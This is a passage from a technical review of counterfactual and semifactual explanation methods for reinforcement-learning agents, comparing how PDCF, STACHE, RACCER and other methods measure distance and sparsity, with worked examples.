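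1. *Train the agent.* The agent, or teacher, learns to act from images. Its input is the last four frames of a road seen from above or of a game screen.
2. *Train a student to imitate it.* The student is a small network that takes a short list of features, such as the position and speed of each vehicle. It learns to reproduce the teacher's scores for the available actions.
3. *Find the closest counterfactual for the student.* The search minimises the two-part loss of Wachter and colleagues, with straight-line distance between feature lists. If the action is continuous, the student's output must move by more than δ.
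4. *Check the result on the teacher.* PDCF turns the altered feature list back into images and shows them to the teacher. The counterfactual is valid only if the teacher abandons its original action and chooses the same new action as the student.

The researchers tested PDCF on simulated highway driving, a simulated roundabout and the video game *Pong*. In each, they trained agents with three common algorithms: DQN, which learns action values, and A2C and PPO, which adjust the policy directly. The share of valid counterfactuals varied widely:

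| Algorithm | Highway | Roundabout | *Pong* |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 87% | 61% | 89% |
| A2C | 97% | 68% | 76% |
| PPO | 97% | 87% | 92% |

The driving agents had five actions and the *Pong* agents had three, all of them discrete. The experiments therefore don't test the δ rule or show how to set δ.

The check on the teacher is necessary because the student is a different model, so a counterfactual for the student may not hold for the teacher. Suppose the student starts braking at a gap of 30 metres and the teacher at 28. The closest counterfactual for the student has a gap of 30 metres, where the teacher still keeps its speed. Such errors are especially likely because the search moves towards the student's decision boundary, where a small disagreement between the models is enough to change the action. Requiring a margin from the student should make the result more likely to hold for the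 teacher, but it also increases the distance from the original input.

The check is needed even when a student and its teacher earn similar rewards. The driving students earned between 83% and 102% of their teachers' rewards, but 39% of the candidates for the DQN agent at the roundabout failed the check. In *Pong*, one student of the DQN agent averaged a perfect 21 points while its teacher averaged 19.3, so the two must have acted differently somewhere. Another student of the same teacher, trained with a different loss function, averaged 5.6.

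Poor imitation may not explain every failure, because some candidates may not have changed even the student's action. The weight λ on reaching the desired output also has a large effect. For the PPO agent on the highway, lowering λ from 0.99 to 0.1 cut validity from 97% to 22%, while the share of changed pixels fell from 1.9% to 0.4%. This is consistent with using a soft penalty, which allows the search to settle on a candidate that doesn't reach the desired output.

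A counterfactual that passes the check is valid for the teacher but may not be the closest one. If the teacher started braking at 32 metres, the student's answer of 30 metres would pass, although a smaller change would have been enough. PDCF could reduce this error by moving the valid counterfactual back towards the original and checking the teacher at each step.

### Semifactuals

Unlike a counterfactual, a *semifactual* shows a change that would have left the agent's action the same, usually in the form "even if". For classifiers, researchers often look for the most distant case with the same output:

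maximise d(s, s') subject to π(s') = π(s)

In the braking example, a semifactual is "even if the gap had been 31 metres, the car would most likely have kept its speed". Together with the counterfactual at 30 metres, it shows that the decision changes between 30 and 31 metres. Semifactuals can also show that a feature matters less than the user thought, as when the taxi picks up its passenger even if she wants to go to a different stop.

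Distance alone is a poor guide, however. The car would also keep its speed at a gap of 400 metres, much further from the original than 31 metres, but nobody would have expected it to brake there. Gajcin calls the missing property *argument strength*. If a medical system chooses the most aggressive treatment for a patient, learning that it would do the same for a milder case is informative, while learning that it would do so for someone twice as ill is not. Even a strong semifactual covers only one state, and being certain about the states in between would require searching the whole region.

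Gajcin's method for agents, SGRL, looks for semifactuals within five actions of the original state or of a recent earlier one. It favours states that are few steps away and likely under the policy. The states should also follow unexpected events and lie where the agent would often have chosen the alternative action. (The printed formula for unexpectedness rewards likely events instead, probably because of a missing "1 −".) SGRL thus looks for surprising events rather than a large change in the features. An example is a drought that leaves a farming agent's advice unchanged.

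It also relaxes the requirement that the output stay the same. The user names an action a', and a state qualifies if the agent still doesn't choose it:

π(s') ≠ a'

If a car kept its lane and the user asks why it didn't brake, a state in which it changes lanes counts as a semifactual. Gajcin chose this definition because it directly answers "why not?" questions, unlike a state in which the agent keeps its original action. But users could misunderstand it if they take "even if" to mean that the agent would have done the same.

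In four simulated environments, every semifactual from SGRL obeyed the environment's rules. In a farming simulation, 83% of the semifactuals from S-GEN, a method that Gajcin adapted from classifiers, obeyed the rules when it generated one per question, and 40% did when it generated three. In the highway simulation, SGRL took more than 11 minutes per question, while S-GEN took about one minute to generate a single semifactual.

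It is less clear whether semifactuals help people. Gajcin cites an experiment by the psychologists McCloy and Byrne (2002) in which people read about a man who had an allergic reaction to a dessert. Those who read that he would have reacted even if he had chosen another dessert saw a weaker causal link between his choice and the reaction. This effect is useful if the choice made no difference, but an unrepresentative semifactual could persuade people to dismiss a feature that does matter.

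Gajcin also showed 90 people examples of an agent's decisions in a small grid game, with semifactuals from one of three methods, and asked them to predict the agent's actions in new states. People who saw semifactuals from the two versions of SGRL were right 78% and 75% of the time, against 69% for S-GEN, but the differences weren't statistically significant. No group saw counterfactuals or went without explanations, so the study can't show whether semifactuals work better than counterfactuals or no explanation.

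## How should the distance between two states be measured?

A search for the closest counterfactual has to compare changes in features that usually have different units, and the choice of units can change which counterfactual is closest. Suppose a car would brake less hard if its speed fell by 5 m/s, or if the gap to the car ahead grew by 8 m. The L1 distances are 5 and 8, so the speed change is closer. If speed is measured in kilometres per hour instead, the same speed change is 18, so the gap change is closer, even though the car drives the same way.

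### Scaling each feature

The usual remedy is to divide the change in each feature j by a number cⱼ that reflects how much that feature typically varies:

d(s, s') = Σ |s'ⱼ − sⱼ| / cⱼ

If speed typically varies by 2 m/s and the gap by 20 m, a speed change of 5 m/s counts as 5/2 = 2.5 and a gap change of 8 m counts as 8/20 = 0.4. The state with the changed gap is now closer to the original. Switching to kilometres per hour makes no difference, because it multiplies both the change in speed and its typical variation by 3.6.

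The law-school data of Wachter and colleagues show how badly an unscaled distance can behave. Among the five students they print, exam scores run from 18 to 48 but grade averages only from 2.4 to 3.7. Plain squared distance treats one point of either as the same change. With race held fixed, the search moved one student's grade average from 3.7 to −1.6 and the exam score by only about 2 points. Another student would have needed a grade average of 8.4. After scaling, the first student's average moved only to 3.5. (The printed formula divides each squared change by the standard deviation instead of its square, so some dependence on units remains.)

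A designer can measure a feature's variation in several ways. Suppose the designer records five gaps: 20, 25, 30, 35 and, on an empty road, 200 metres.

| Scale | Definition | Value here | An 8 m change counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Largest value minus smallest | 180 m | 0.04 |
| Standard deviation | Root of the mean squared distance from the mean | 69 m | 0.12 |
| Median absolute deviation (MAD) | Median distance from the median | 5 m | 1.60 |

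The median gap is 30 metres, and the distances from it are 10, 5, 0, 5 and 170, so the MAD is 5. The one empty road makes the range 36 times as large as the MAD. Wachter and colleagues chose the MAD because it resists such outliers. However, if more than half of the recorded values are identical, the MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero. This is likely for a feature such as the number of pedestrians in front of the car, which is usually 0.

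All three scales normally come from recorded data. *CERTIFAI* (2019), which describes a genetic search for classifiers, uses unscaled L1 as its default for numerical features because MAD scaling needs training data. For an agent, the designer can run the policy and record the states, but the scale then depends on how that policy behaves. If a cautious driver's gap typically varied by only 3 metres, the 8-metre change would count as 2.7, compared with 2.5 for speed, so the speed change would be closer again. A comparison of two agents should therefore use the same scales for both. Limits from the environment, such as the four rows that a taxi can move, require no recordings, but a limit that is too wide makes a feature's changes count for less, just as an outlier does.

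### Numbers and labels together

Scaling doesn't help with labels such as the taxi's four stops, because there is no meaningful difference to divide. *Gower distance*, the default in *counterfactuals*, handles both kinds of feature. For p features it is

d(s, s') = (1/p) · Σ δⱼ

where δⱼ is |s'ⱼ − sⱼ| divided by the feature's range if the feature is a number. If it is a label, δⱼ is 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they match. For ordered labels, such as low, medium and high, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) replaces each label with its rank and treats the rank as a number.

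Each feature contributes at most 1/p as long as its values stay within the range. For the taxi, moving one row gives (1/4)/4 = 0.0625, while moving the passenger to another stop gives 1/4 = 0.25. A changed label counts as much as driving across the whole grid, so the search will tend to change numeric features first.

The What-If Tool, a program for exploring classifiers, instead counts a changed label as the probability that two random examples share a value for that label. With four equally common stops, a change counts as 0.25. For a road that is dry in 90% of the records and wet in 10%, it counts as 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so changing a label that rarely varies counts for more. This is reasonable if rare changes seem large to the user. But a driver may well want to know what the car would do on a wet road because wet roads are rare.

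### Features that vary together

Gower distance and scaled L1 treat features as independent. In traffic, faster cars usually keep longer gaps, so raising the speed and the gap together gives a more typical state than raising the speed alone. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* warns that methods can return unrealistic counterfactuals when they ignore such correlations. *Mahalanobis distance* takes them into account:

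d(s, s') = √((s' − s)ᵀ C⁻¹ (s' − s))

Here C is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together. *FOCUS* (2019) describes this distance as equal to straight-line distance when the features are uncorrelated. That is true only if every feature also has a variance of 1. For uncorrelated features with other variances, it equals straight-line distance after dividing each feature by its standard deviation.

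For two features with scaled changes z₁ and z₂ and correlation ρ, the formula becomes

d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose the standard deviations are 2 m/s and 20 m and the correlation is 0.8:

| Change in speed | Change in gap | Scaled straight-line distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 m/s | +20 m | 1.41 | 1.05 |
| +2 m/s | None | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| +2 m/s | −20 m | 1.41 | 3.16 |

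Changing both features in the way they usually vary together gives a smaller Mahalanobis distance than changing speed alone. Changing both makes the counterfactual more plausible but less sparse, so a designer who wants short explanations has to limit the number of changed features separately.

The agent may also have caused the correlation. If speed and gap rise together because the policy keeps a safe distance, a state with high speed and a short gap counts as far away, although a developer may most want to know what the car does there. The formula also fails when other features fully determine one of the features, because C then has no inverse. This happens, for instance, if the state lists the positions of both cars as well as the gap between them.

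Mahalanobis distance can also take a lot of computation to optimise. *Constraint-Reduced MILP with Local Outlier Factor Modeling for Plausible Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) describes DACE, an earlier method for classifiers that adds a penalty for isolated points to the squared distance. Solving this exactly required too much computation, so DACE instead uses a simpler penalty and a sum of absolute values in place of the squares.

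None of these measures is standard. *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024) lists scaled L1, Euclidean, Mahalanobis and edit distances used in earlier work, and Gajcin and Dusparic point out that using different measures makes methods hard to compare.

### An exact search over neighbouring states

STACHE, which found the taxi counterfactuals described earlier, starts from a distance that the user defines. The user lists the features, the values each can take, and whether each is a number or a label. Elashkin and Grumberg call this a *user-defined factorization*. For the taxi, the row and column are numbers, and the passenger's location and the destination are labels. The distance adds up the absolute changes in the numbers (Manhattan distance) and the count of changed labels (Hamming distance):

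d(s, s') = Σ |s'ⱼ − sⱼ| over numbers + Σ [s'ⱼ ≠ sⱼ] over labels

The bracket is 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they don't. The terms are not scaled, so a difference of one row counts as much as one changed label. Two states are neighbours if the distance between them is 1.

STACHE returns the closest counterfactuals together with a *robustness region*, the set of states that can be reached from the original through a chain of neighbours without changing the agent's action. A perfect driver also picks up the passenger when both are at Green, but that state isn't in the region around the corner state, because reaching it would require moving the taxi and the passenger separately, through states where they are apart and picking up is wrong.

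The algorithm is a breadth-first search:

1. Put the original state in a queue.
2. Take the first state from the queue and ask the policy for its action.
3. If the action is the same as in the original, add the state to the region and put its unvisited neighbours at the back of the queue.
4. If the action is different, record the state as a counterfactual and don't search beyond it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty, then keep the closest counterfactuals.

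The search handles every state at distance 1 before any at distance 2, and so on. All states closer than the nearest counterfactual share the original action, so the search passes through them and can't miss that counterfactual. The search also queries the agent itself instead of a simpler copy, so it avoids the imitation errors that made some of PDCF's candidates fail.

This proof requires every combination of feature values to count as a state. If the search skipped impossible combinations, it might have to go around them, and its number of steps would then no longer equal the distance. Including impossible combinations keeps the search exact, but also lets it return states that never occur.

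The search queries the policy once per visited state, which is trivial for 500 taxi states, but the number of states grows quickly with the number of features. A state with 38 whole-number features, as many as in the bike-sharing simulation, has 76 neighbours at distance 1, 2,888 states at distance 2 and about 21 million at distance 5, if no feature is near its limits. A shorter version, STACHE-CUTOFF, stops after the first distance at which the action changes, so it is fast when a counterfactual is nearby but not when the decision is very stable. Continuous features would also need to be rounded to a grid first.

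### What the regions show about an agent

Elashkin and Grumberg compared a taxi agent before training, halfway through and at the end. In one state, the taxi is in the corner with its passenger, who wants to go to Yellow. In the other, the taxi is one column to the right and the passenger is waiting at Yellow to go to Green.

| Stage of training | Corner: action | Corner: region | Second state: action | Second state: region |
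|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | North, into the wall | 9 states | – | – |
| Halfway | Pick up | 3 states | North, away from the passenger | 1 state |
| Fully trained | Pick up | 3 states | South | 125 states |

The three pick-up states differ only in the destination. A larger region would be wrong here, because picking up is correct only where the passenger is. A large region makes sense for driving south, since the same direction suits many combinations of passenger location and destination. Elashkin and Grumberg conclude that training shrinks the regions of precise actions and enlarges the regions of navigation actions. Both examples fit this conclusion, but two starting states are weak evidence for a general rule.

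The size of a region also depends on ties. From the second state, driving south first and driving west first both reach Yellow in five moves. The nearest counterfactual shown for this state switches from south to west, so part of the region's edge may be a near tie of the kind described above. The count of 125 may also include states that never occur.

They ran a similar test in MiniGrid, where an agent walks through a small empty room to a goal. The features were the agent's position, its direction and the goal's position. In one state the agent walked forward, and the region had 16 states, forming a corridor in which it would keep walking. In another it also walked forward, but the region had only two states, and moving the agent up by one square made it turn right instead. The goal was still ahead of it and nothing was in the way, so the turn probably wasted a step.

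This finding is useful to developers because an agent can earn high rewards and still have such weak spots. But as the pick-up example shows, a small region is little evidence of a weak spot unless they know the right action in the neighbouring states.

### How the encoding changes what is nearest

How the user factors the state can change the answer even if the agent stays the same. In the corner state, for example, the passenger's stop could be represented as a label, as in STACHE, as one of Gymnasium's code numbers (Red 0, Green 1, Yellow 2, Blue 3), or as a position on the grid.

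| Change to the corner state | Stop as label | Stop as code number | Stop as grid position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi one row lower | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Passenger at Green | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Passenger at Yellow | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Passenger at Blue | 1 | 3 | 7 |

A perfect driver no longer picks up the passenger after any of these changes. With labels, all four changes tie as nearest. With code numbers, only the first two tie, because Green happens to come right after Red in the code. With grid positions, the taxi's move alone is nearest. Using code numbers is a mistake, but the other two measures are defensible. Labels suit a user who asks which facts matter, while grid positions suit one who thinks of the passenger as walking to another stop.

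Even labels can discard useful information. In MiniGrid, an agent needs one turn to face left or right and two to face backwards, but Elashkin and Grumberg count any change of direction as 1. They acknowledge that the explanations are only as good as the factorization, and that raw pixels would make poor features. For agents that take images as input, researchers often measure distance in a compressed representation instead.

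### Counting steps in the environment

None of these distances takes the rules of the environment into account. *Step distance* does: it is the smallest number of actions that lead from the original state to the counterfactual. For the corner state, the two kinds of distance can be very different:

| Change | Feature distance (STACHE) | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi one row lower | 1 | 1 |
| Passenger at Green | 1 | 18 |
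| Destination Blue | 1 | Impossible |

To leave the passenger at Green and return to the corner, the taxi must pick her up, make eight moves around a wall, drop her off and make eight moves back. No action changes the destination during an episode.

Gajcin and Dusparic's chess example, a pair of similar positions that no legal moves connect, came from a search by features. They asked in what position moving a piece from c4 to c8 would be the best move, and searched with FACE, a method for classifiers. FACE links similar examples in a dataset and looks for a counterfactual that it can reach through regions with many examples. A link only means that two positions are similar, so a chain of realistic positions may not be a possible game.

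Chess also shows that step distance, unlike feature distance, depends on direction. Pawns never move backwards and captured pieces don't return, so one move can lead to a position from which the previous one can't be reached.

Feature distance can also overstate how far apart two states are. On a highway, every car is moving, so the state one step later may differ in nearly every feature. A search for few and small changes would reject that state, even though it is about to occur.

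Step distance is harder to compute. Gajcin and Dusparic note that an exact answer would require a shortest-path search over all possible transitions, which takes too much computation in large environments. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) considers *bisimulation distances* for states with no other distance. These also use the environment's dynamics, treating two states as close if the same actions have similar consequences in both. They also take a lot of computation, and it is hard to explain to a user why two states are a particular distance apart.

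### RACCER's three measures

RACCER avoids the full shortest-path search by exploring action sequences from the current state. As described earlier, it scores each sequence with a weighted sum and discards those that don't end in the desired action. Gajcin and Dusparic define three measures, all of which are better when lower:

- *Reachability* is the number of actions in the sequence, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
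- *Fidelity* is 1 minus the probability that the agent would choose these actions itself. RACCER multiplies the softmax probabilities of the actions along the sequence.
- *Stochastic uncertainty* is 1 minus the probability that the agent will choose the desired action at the end. RACCER estimates it by running the same sequence several times and counting how often this happens.

The fidelity measure is included because a short route can misrepresent the agent's behavior. In the paper's example, an agent can open a door after collecting either a red or a blue key, and it prefers the blue one. A counterfactual in which it collects the red key is possible but gives little information about how this agent behaves.

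The shortest sequence isn't always the best. Suppose the limit is 20 actions and all three weights are 1. Sequence A has two actions that the agent would choose with a combined probability of 0.3, and sequence B has six that it would choose with probability 0.9 each. Both lead to the desired action nine times out of ten.

| Sequence | Reachability | Fidelity | Uncertainty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
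| A | 2/20 = 0.10 | 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| B | 6/20 = 0.30 | 1 − 0.9⁶ = 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

B wins even though it is three times as long. Fidelity also penalises length indirectly, because each extra action multiplies the probability by a number below 1.

The drawback of a very good fidelity score is that the counterfactual is closer to a forecast than to an alternative. The agent would almost certainly take every action in the sequence, so it is already heading for that state. For example, "The agent will shoot in three steps, when it is level with the dragon" is a forecast, though it can reveal what the agent is waiting for.

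RACCER builds a tree in which each node is a state and each branch is an action. In every round, it walks from the root to a leaf, adds the states that each possible action leads to, scores them and passes the scores back up. At each node n it follows the action with the highest value of

Q(n, a) + C · √(ln N(n) / N(n, a))

Q(n, a) is the average score of the states reached through action a, not the agent's action value, and N counts visits to the node and uses of the action. The second term is large for actions that the search has rarely tried, and C sets the weight of this term. If an action can have several results, the search samples them. After 300 rounds, RACCER returns the best valid state in the tree. Unlike STACHE, it can't guarantee that no better one exists.

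### How RACCER performed

Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL, a generative network that turns a state into a similar one in which the agent should choose another action. They used two small environments. In Stochastic GridWorld, an agent tries to shoot a dragon while trees and walls in its way can grow back. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a grid where moves on ice sometimes fail. They asked 500 questions about a fully trained agent in Stochastic GridWorld and 400 about one in Frozen Lake.

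| Measure | GridWorld: GANterfactual-RL | GridWorld: RACCER | Frozen Lake: GANterfactual-RL | Frozen Lake: RACCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with an answer | 100% | 75% | 100% | 81% |
| Valid answers | 58% | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| Realistic answers | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of features changed | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Reachability | 0.98 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
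| Stochastic uncertainty | 0.99 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

The last three rows exaggerate the difference. GANterfactual-RL doesn't produce action sequences, so the researchers looked for its states in a tree of the agent's possible moves and scored any state they couldn't find as 1, the worst value. A reachability of 0.98 therefore mostly means that the state wasn't in the tree. RACCER's perfect validity is also a result of its filter. RACCER still leads on the share of all questions that received a valid answer, which is a fairer comparison, with 75% against 58% in GridWorld and 81% against 46% in Frozen Lake.

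Many of RACCER's missing answers were unavoidable, because the agent would never have taken the action in question. This explains 80 of the 123 missing answers in GridWorld, leaving 43 (8.6% of all questions), and 72 of the 77 in Frozen Lake, leaving five (1.25%, though the paper prints 0.0125%).

RACCER also changed fewer features, although it doesn't optimise for that. Gajcin and Dusparic suspect that GANterfactual-RL does worse because its designers built it for images. The environments probably help RACCER too, since a few moves on a grid can't change much. On a highway, where everything moves at once, short action sequences might not give sparse counterfactuals.

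They repeated the test with agents that had only a tenth of the training, and describe RACCER's performance as comparable. The quality of its answers was comparable, but in Frozen Lake the share of questions it could answer fell from 81% to 44%, and GANterfactual-RL's validity fell to 20%. In a user study, people who saw RACCER's counterfactuals predicted the agent's actions somewhat better.

### Advice to a user or a test of the policy

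Gajcin and Dusparic favour step distance because they expect users to act on the explanation. A user who can't reach the counterfactual from the present state, or who reaches it and finds that the result has changed, loses time and trust. In their *StarCraft* example, a helpful explanation of why the agent doesn't attack is that the player must build an army first. This gives the user an action that the rules allow, whereas a similar-looking state that already includes an army doesn't show how to get one.

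Elashkin and Grumberg want to know how the policy responds to each feature, so it doesn't matter to them whether play could lead from one state to the other. They deliberately include states the agent may never meet. In MiniGrid, this exposed cases where the agent would have turned towards a wall if it had been facing another way, which an ordinary evaluation didn't show. Their method also needs only the agent's outputs, whereas RACCER needs the environment's dynamics, as Saulières notes.

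Both positions are reasonable for their own purpose, but each has a limitation. A network's output in a state that never occurs may be arbitrary, so a fault there matters only if something could produce that input, such as a broken sensor or a change in the environment. Step distance rules out many ordinary explanations. If an agent can't put down a key once it has picked it up, no sequence of actions leads from holding the blue key to holding the red one. But "If it had taken the red key, it would have gone to the other door" is still a sensible answer to a question about the past. RACCER only searches forward from the current state, and Gajcin and Dusparic leave explanations of past decisions to future work.

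For questions of this kind, a designer could require only that the counterfactual be reachable from some starting state, and then rank the candidates by feature distance. In the taxi environment, 404 of the 500 states meet this condition. The ranking would leave out the 96 states that never occur, but would include states in which the passenger has a different destination, even though no action can change the destination during a ride. In larger environments, where nobody can list the reachable states, the designer could use recordings of several different policies instead, though these would miss any state that none of the policies visited.

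## How can the number of changed features be counted and kept small?

L0 counts the features that differ between two states. This works for the taxi, whose features are all whole numbers or labels. With a continuous feature, however, a speed change of 0.001 m/s adds as much to L0 as a change of 10 m/s.

### What counts as a change

One remedy is to count a feature as changed only if it moves by more than a set tolerance. *CounterFlowNet* (Furman, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) uses 5% of the feature's range for continuous features. However, a tolerance can hide the change that matters. In the driving example above, the car braked less hard when the gap grew by 8 metres. The recorded gaps had a range of 180 metres, so the tolerance would be 9 metres and that counterfactual would have no changed features. It is safer to set every change below the tolerance back to zero and query the agent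 again. If the counterfactual is still valid, the small changes weren't needed; otherwise, at least one of them should count.

Labels cause a different problem because a neural network usually receives a label as several inputs, one for each possible value, with a 1 for the current value and 0 for the rest. In this *one-hot encoding*, moving the taxi's passenger from Red to Green changes two inputs but only one feature, so the count should use the labels. A search over the inputs can also end at 0.6 for Red and 0.4 for Green, which is not a location. Samoilescu, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), in *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning*, choose the most probable label before they query the model. They measure L0 on labels and L1 on numbers, and call both "sparsity", although L1 is a distance.

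Some features can only change together. If a bike-sharing network has a fixed number of bikes, one station can gain five only if they come from somewhere else, so any plausible change to the bike counts has an L0 of at least 2. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of a person who is told to get a higher degree and become younger. Their method, DiCE, changes features independently, so they filter out such results afterwards. An alternative is to count only interventions, the features that someone has to set, and not the features that change as a consequence. Gajcin and Dusparic describe a method for classifiers, MINT, that looks for the smallest set of interventions. It needs a full causal model of the features, which is rarely available, but an agent's simulator may be able to compute the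 consequences instead.

Features can also be unequally hard to change. A weighted count allows for this:

Σ wⱼ · [s'ⱼ ≠ sⱼ]

The bracket is 1 if feature j has changed, and wⱼ is the penalty weight for changing it. Mothilal and colleagues argue against basing these weights on how common each label is, because a new degree is hard to get even if many people have one. They let users set the weights. A traffic engineer who can change a speed limit but not the weather might give weather a high weight, or forbid changes to it. Equal weights make more sense for a developer who only wants to understand the policy.

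### Why L0 is hard to minimise

Many searches use gradient descent, which changes each feature in the direction that lowers the loss. L0, the number of changed features, gives no such direction because each feature adds 0 if it is unchanged and 1 if it has changed, however large the change.

L0 is also non-convex, because the midpoint of two sparse changes can be less sparse than either. For the controller 3a + 2b + c, (2, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0) each reach an output of 6 by changing one feature, but their midpoint, (1, 1.5, 0), changes two. Mothilal and colleagues therefore leave L0 out of their loss and deal with sparsity after the search.

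An exact method would have to try different sets of features. A state with 38 features has about 275 billion possible sets, but only 741 of them contain one or two features. Finding a very sparse counterfactual can therefore be easy, while proving that the sparsest one changes ten features is usually impractical.

### L1 and elastic-net penalties

L1 is easier to minimise, and it can set small changes to exactly zero. Suppose that a search without a penalty would move three features by 1.5, 0.8 and 0.1, and that any departure from these values costs half its square. Adding a penalty to that cost gives:

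| Penalty added | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 × L1 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Half the squared L2 length | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Both (elastic net) | 0.65 | 0.3 | 0 |

The L1 penalty shrinks each change by 0.2 and removes any change smaller than that. The squared penalty halves every change but removes none, because it is almost zero for small changes.

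L1 is a good substitute for L0 when the features are on comparable scales, the output responds roughly in proportion to each change, and the most effective features can change enough before reaching their limits. As shown earlier, minimizing L1 can change more features than minimizing L0 would when a feature reaches its limit or has less effect the further it moves.

*Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) includes "Sparse Wachter", a version of Wachter and colleagues' method with an elastic-net penalty. The penalty's squared part can work against sparsity because, like L2 distance, it favours spreading a change across features.

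Neither penalty lets the designer choose the number of features directly, as *Learning SMaLL Predictors* (2018) points out for sparse classifiers. The optimiser must also be able to set changes to exactly zero, which ordinary gradient steps rarely do. When Lang and colleagues tested a gradient search with an L1 penalty on three sets of recordings, it changed every value in all three.

### A fixed limit

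A hard cap directly limits the number of changed features. According to Lang and colleagues, Keane and Smyth (2020) hold that a good counterfactual for tabular data changes at most two features. Such a cap is easy to explain and keeps the number of feature sets small enough to search. But some decisions can't be changed by altering so few features, and the result also depends on the counting rules above. For example, moving bikes between two stations reaches the two-feature cap if each station counts separately.

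Many counterfactuals may also tie for the fewest changes, with one or two each, as several did for the taxi in its corner. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) compared runs of DiCE that could change any feature with runs that could change only non-sensitive ones. The average number of changes often barely differed. A company could therefore keep race out of its explanations without readers being able to tell from the count. Stating in advance how to break ties, for instance by scaled distance, leaves less room for such selective reporting.

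### Resetting features after the search

Another approach is to find a close counterfactual first and then undo the changes it doesn't need. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, do this with an algorithm called Growing Spheres. They want to minimise L2 length plus a weight times L0, but because L0 is discontinuous they handle the two parts in turn:

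1. Draw random points in a small ball around the original. If any of them gets a different prediction, halve the radius and repeat until none does.
2. Draw points in successive shells further out until one gets a different prediction, and keep the closest such point.
3. Reset the feature with the smallest change to its original value.
4. If the prediction is still different, repeat step 3. Otherwise, return the last valid point.

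Random points usually differ from the original in every feature, so the sparsity comes from the resets. In one example, a model used 58 features to predict whether a news article would be widely shared, and the final explanation changed only two of them.

Laugel and colleagues reset the smallest changes first because these "might be less relevant", but this can be wrong. Suppose the controller brakes when 3a + 2b + c is at least 6, and a search has returned (a, b, c) = (1, 1.5, 2), which gives an output of 8.

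| Resetting rule | What happens | Result | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change first, stop at first failure | Without a, the output is 5, so stop | (1, 1.5, 2) | 3 |
| Smallest change first, skip failures | a and b must stay; without c, the output is 6 | (1, 1.5, 0) | 2 |
| Smallest effect first, stop at first failure | Without c, the output is 6; without a as well, it is 3, so stop | (1, 1.5, 0) | 2 |

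The change in a is the smallest, but it has three times as much effect per unit as the change in c. Skipping resets that fail fixes the problem here, but not always. From (2, 2.1, 2.2), resetting a first leaves an output of 6.4. Neither b nor c can then be reset, so two features remain changed. Resetting c and then b instead leaves (2, 0, 0), with only one feature changed.

If a search has changed only a few features, the designer can feasibly test every combination of resets. Three changed features give six combinations, and ten give 1,022. But even testing them all can't turn (1, 1.5, 2) into (2, 0, 0), because resetting never moves a feature further from its original value. The designer would have to run a new search that can change only feature a.

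Resetting also needs some slack in the output. The controller's closest change by L2, (1.29, 0.86, 0.43), gives an output of exactly 6, so resetting any feature makes the counterfactual invalid. Resetting is easier in the news example because it used a random forest, whose output moves in steps and may not change with most features near a given point.

DiCE also resets features, but first it searches for several counterfactuals using a loss that combines the desired outcome, distance to the original and diversity. It then restores continuous features to their original values, starting with the smaller changes, and stops before the prediction flips back. This may undo a change that another change requires. For example, if the search raised both a person's degree and their age, resetting the age leaves them with a higher degree but without the extra years needed to earn it. Filters for linked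 features should therefore run after the resets.

DiCE's counterfactuals are only moderately sparse. In *Improving Decision Sparsity* (2024), the average number of features DiCE changed ranged from 2.2 to 6.5 depending on the dataset, above Keane and Smyth's limit on all six datasets. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (2024) compared DiCE with a method that directly looks for the fewest features to replace with reference values. That method changed fewer features than DiCE on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending.

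### Sparsity over time

A recording has a value for each feature at each time step, so changes can be sparse in more than one way. Suppose a phone records 12 motion features over 100 steps, or 1,200 values in all:

| What changes | Values changed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 features at every step | 200 | 17% |
| Every feature at 10 steps | 120 | 10% |
| 2 features at 10 steps | 20 | 1.7% |

The total doesn't show whether the changes form a pattern that a user can describe. Twenty changed values might belong to two features during one short movement, or they might be twenty unrelated points. Reporting the number of features, time steps and separate stretches of time is more informative. Lang and colleagues mention one earlier method that limits the features but changes every time step, and another that allows changes in only one continuous stretch.

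Their own method, SPARCE, is the generator network described earlier. It can leave any value unchanged, because its last layer calculates each change as

max(p, 0) − max(n, 0)

where p and n are two numbers from the network. If both are negative, the change is exactly zero, so the network doesn't have to hit one precise value. Lang and colleagues compared SPARCE with three alternatives, of which CounteRGAN, a similar network without this layer, came closest. They used recordings of people walking and jogging, recordings of people catching a ball, and an artificial dataset.

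| Dataset | Share changed: CounteRGAN | Share changed: SPARCE | Average L1: CounteRGAN | Average L1: SPARCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball catching | 100% | 27% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Phone motion | 100% | 22% | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Artificial | 100% | 30% | 0.59 | 0.40 |

SPARCE's counterfactuals were both sparser and closer on average, so sparsity didn't reduce proximity here. The L1 difference is clearest in the artificial data; in the other two datasets, results varied a lot between training runs. The count of changed features exaggerates the difference in sparsity because it includes every nonzero change, however small. If the count ignored changes below a set tolerance, CounteRGAN would probably score below 100%.

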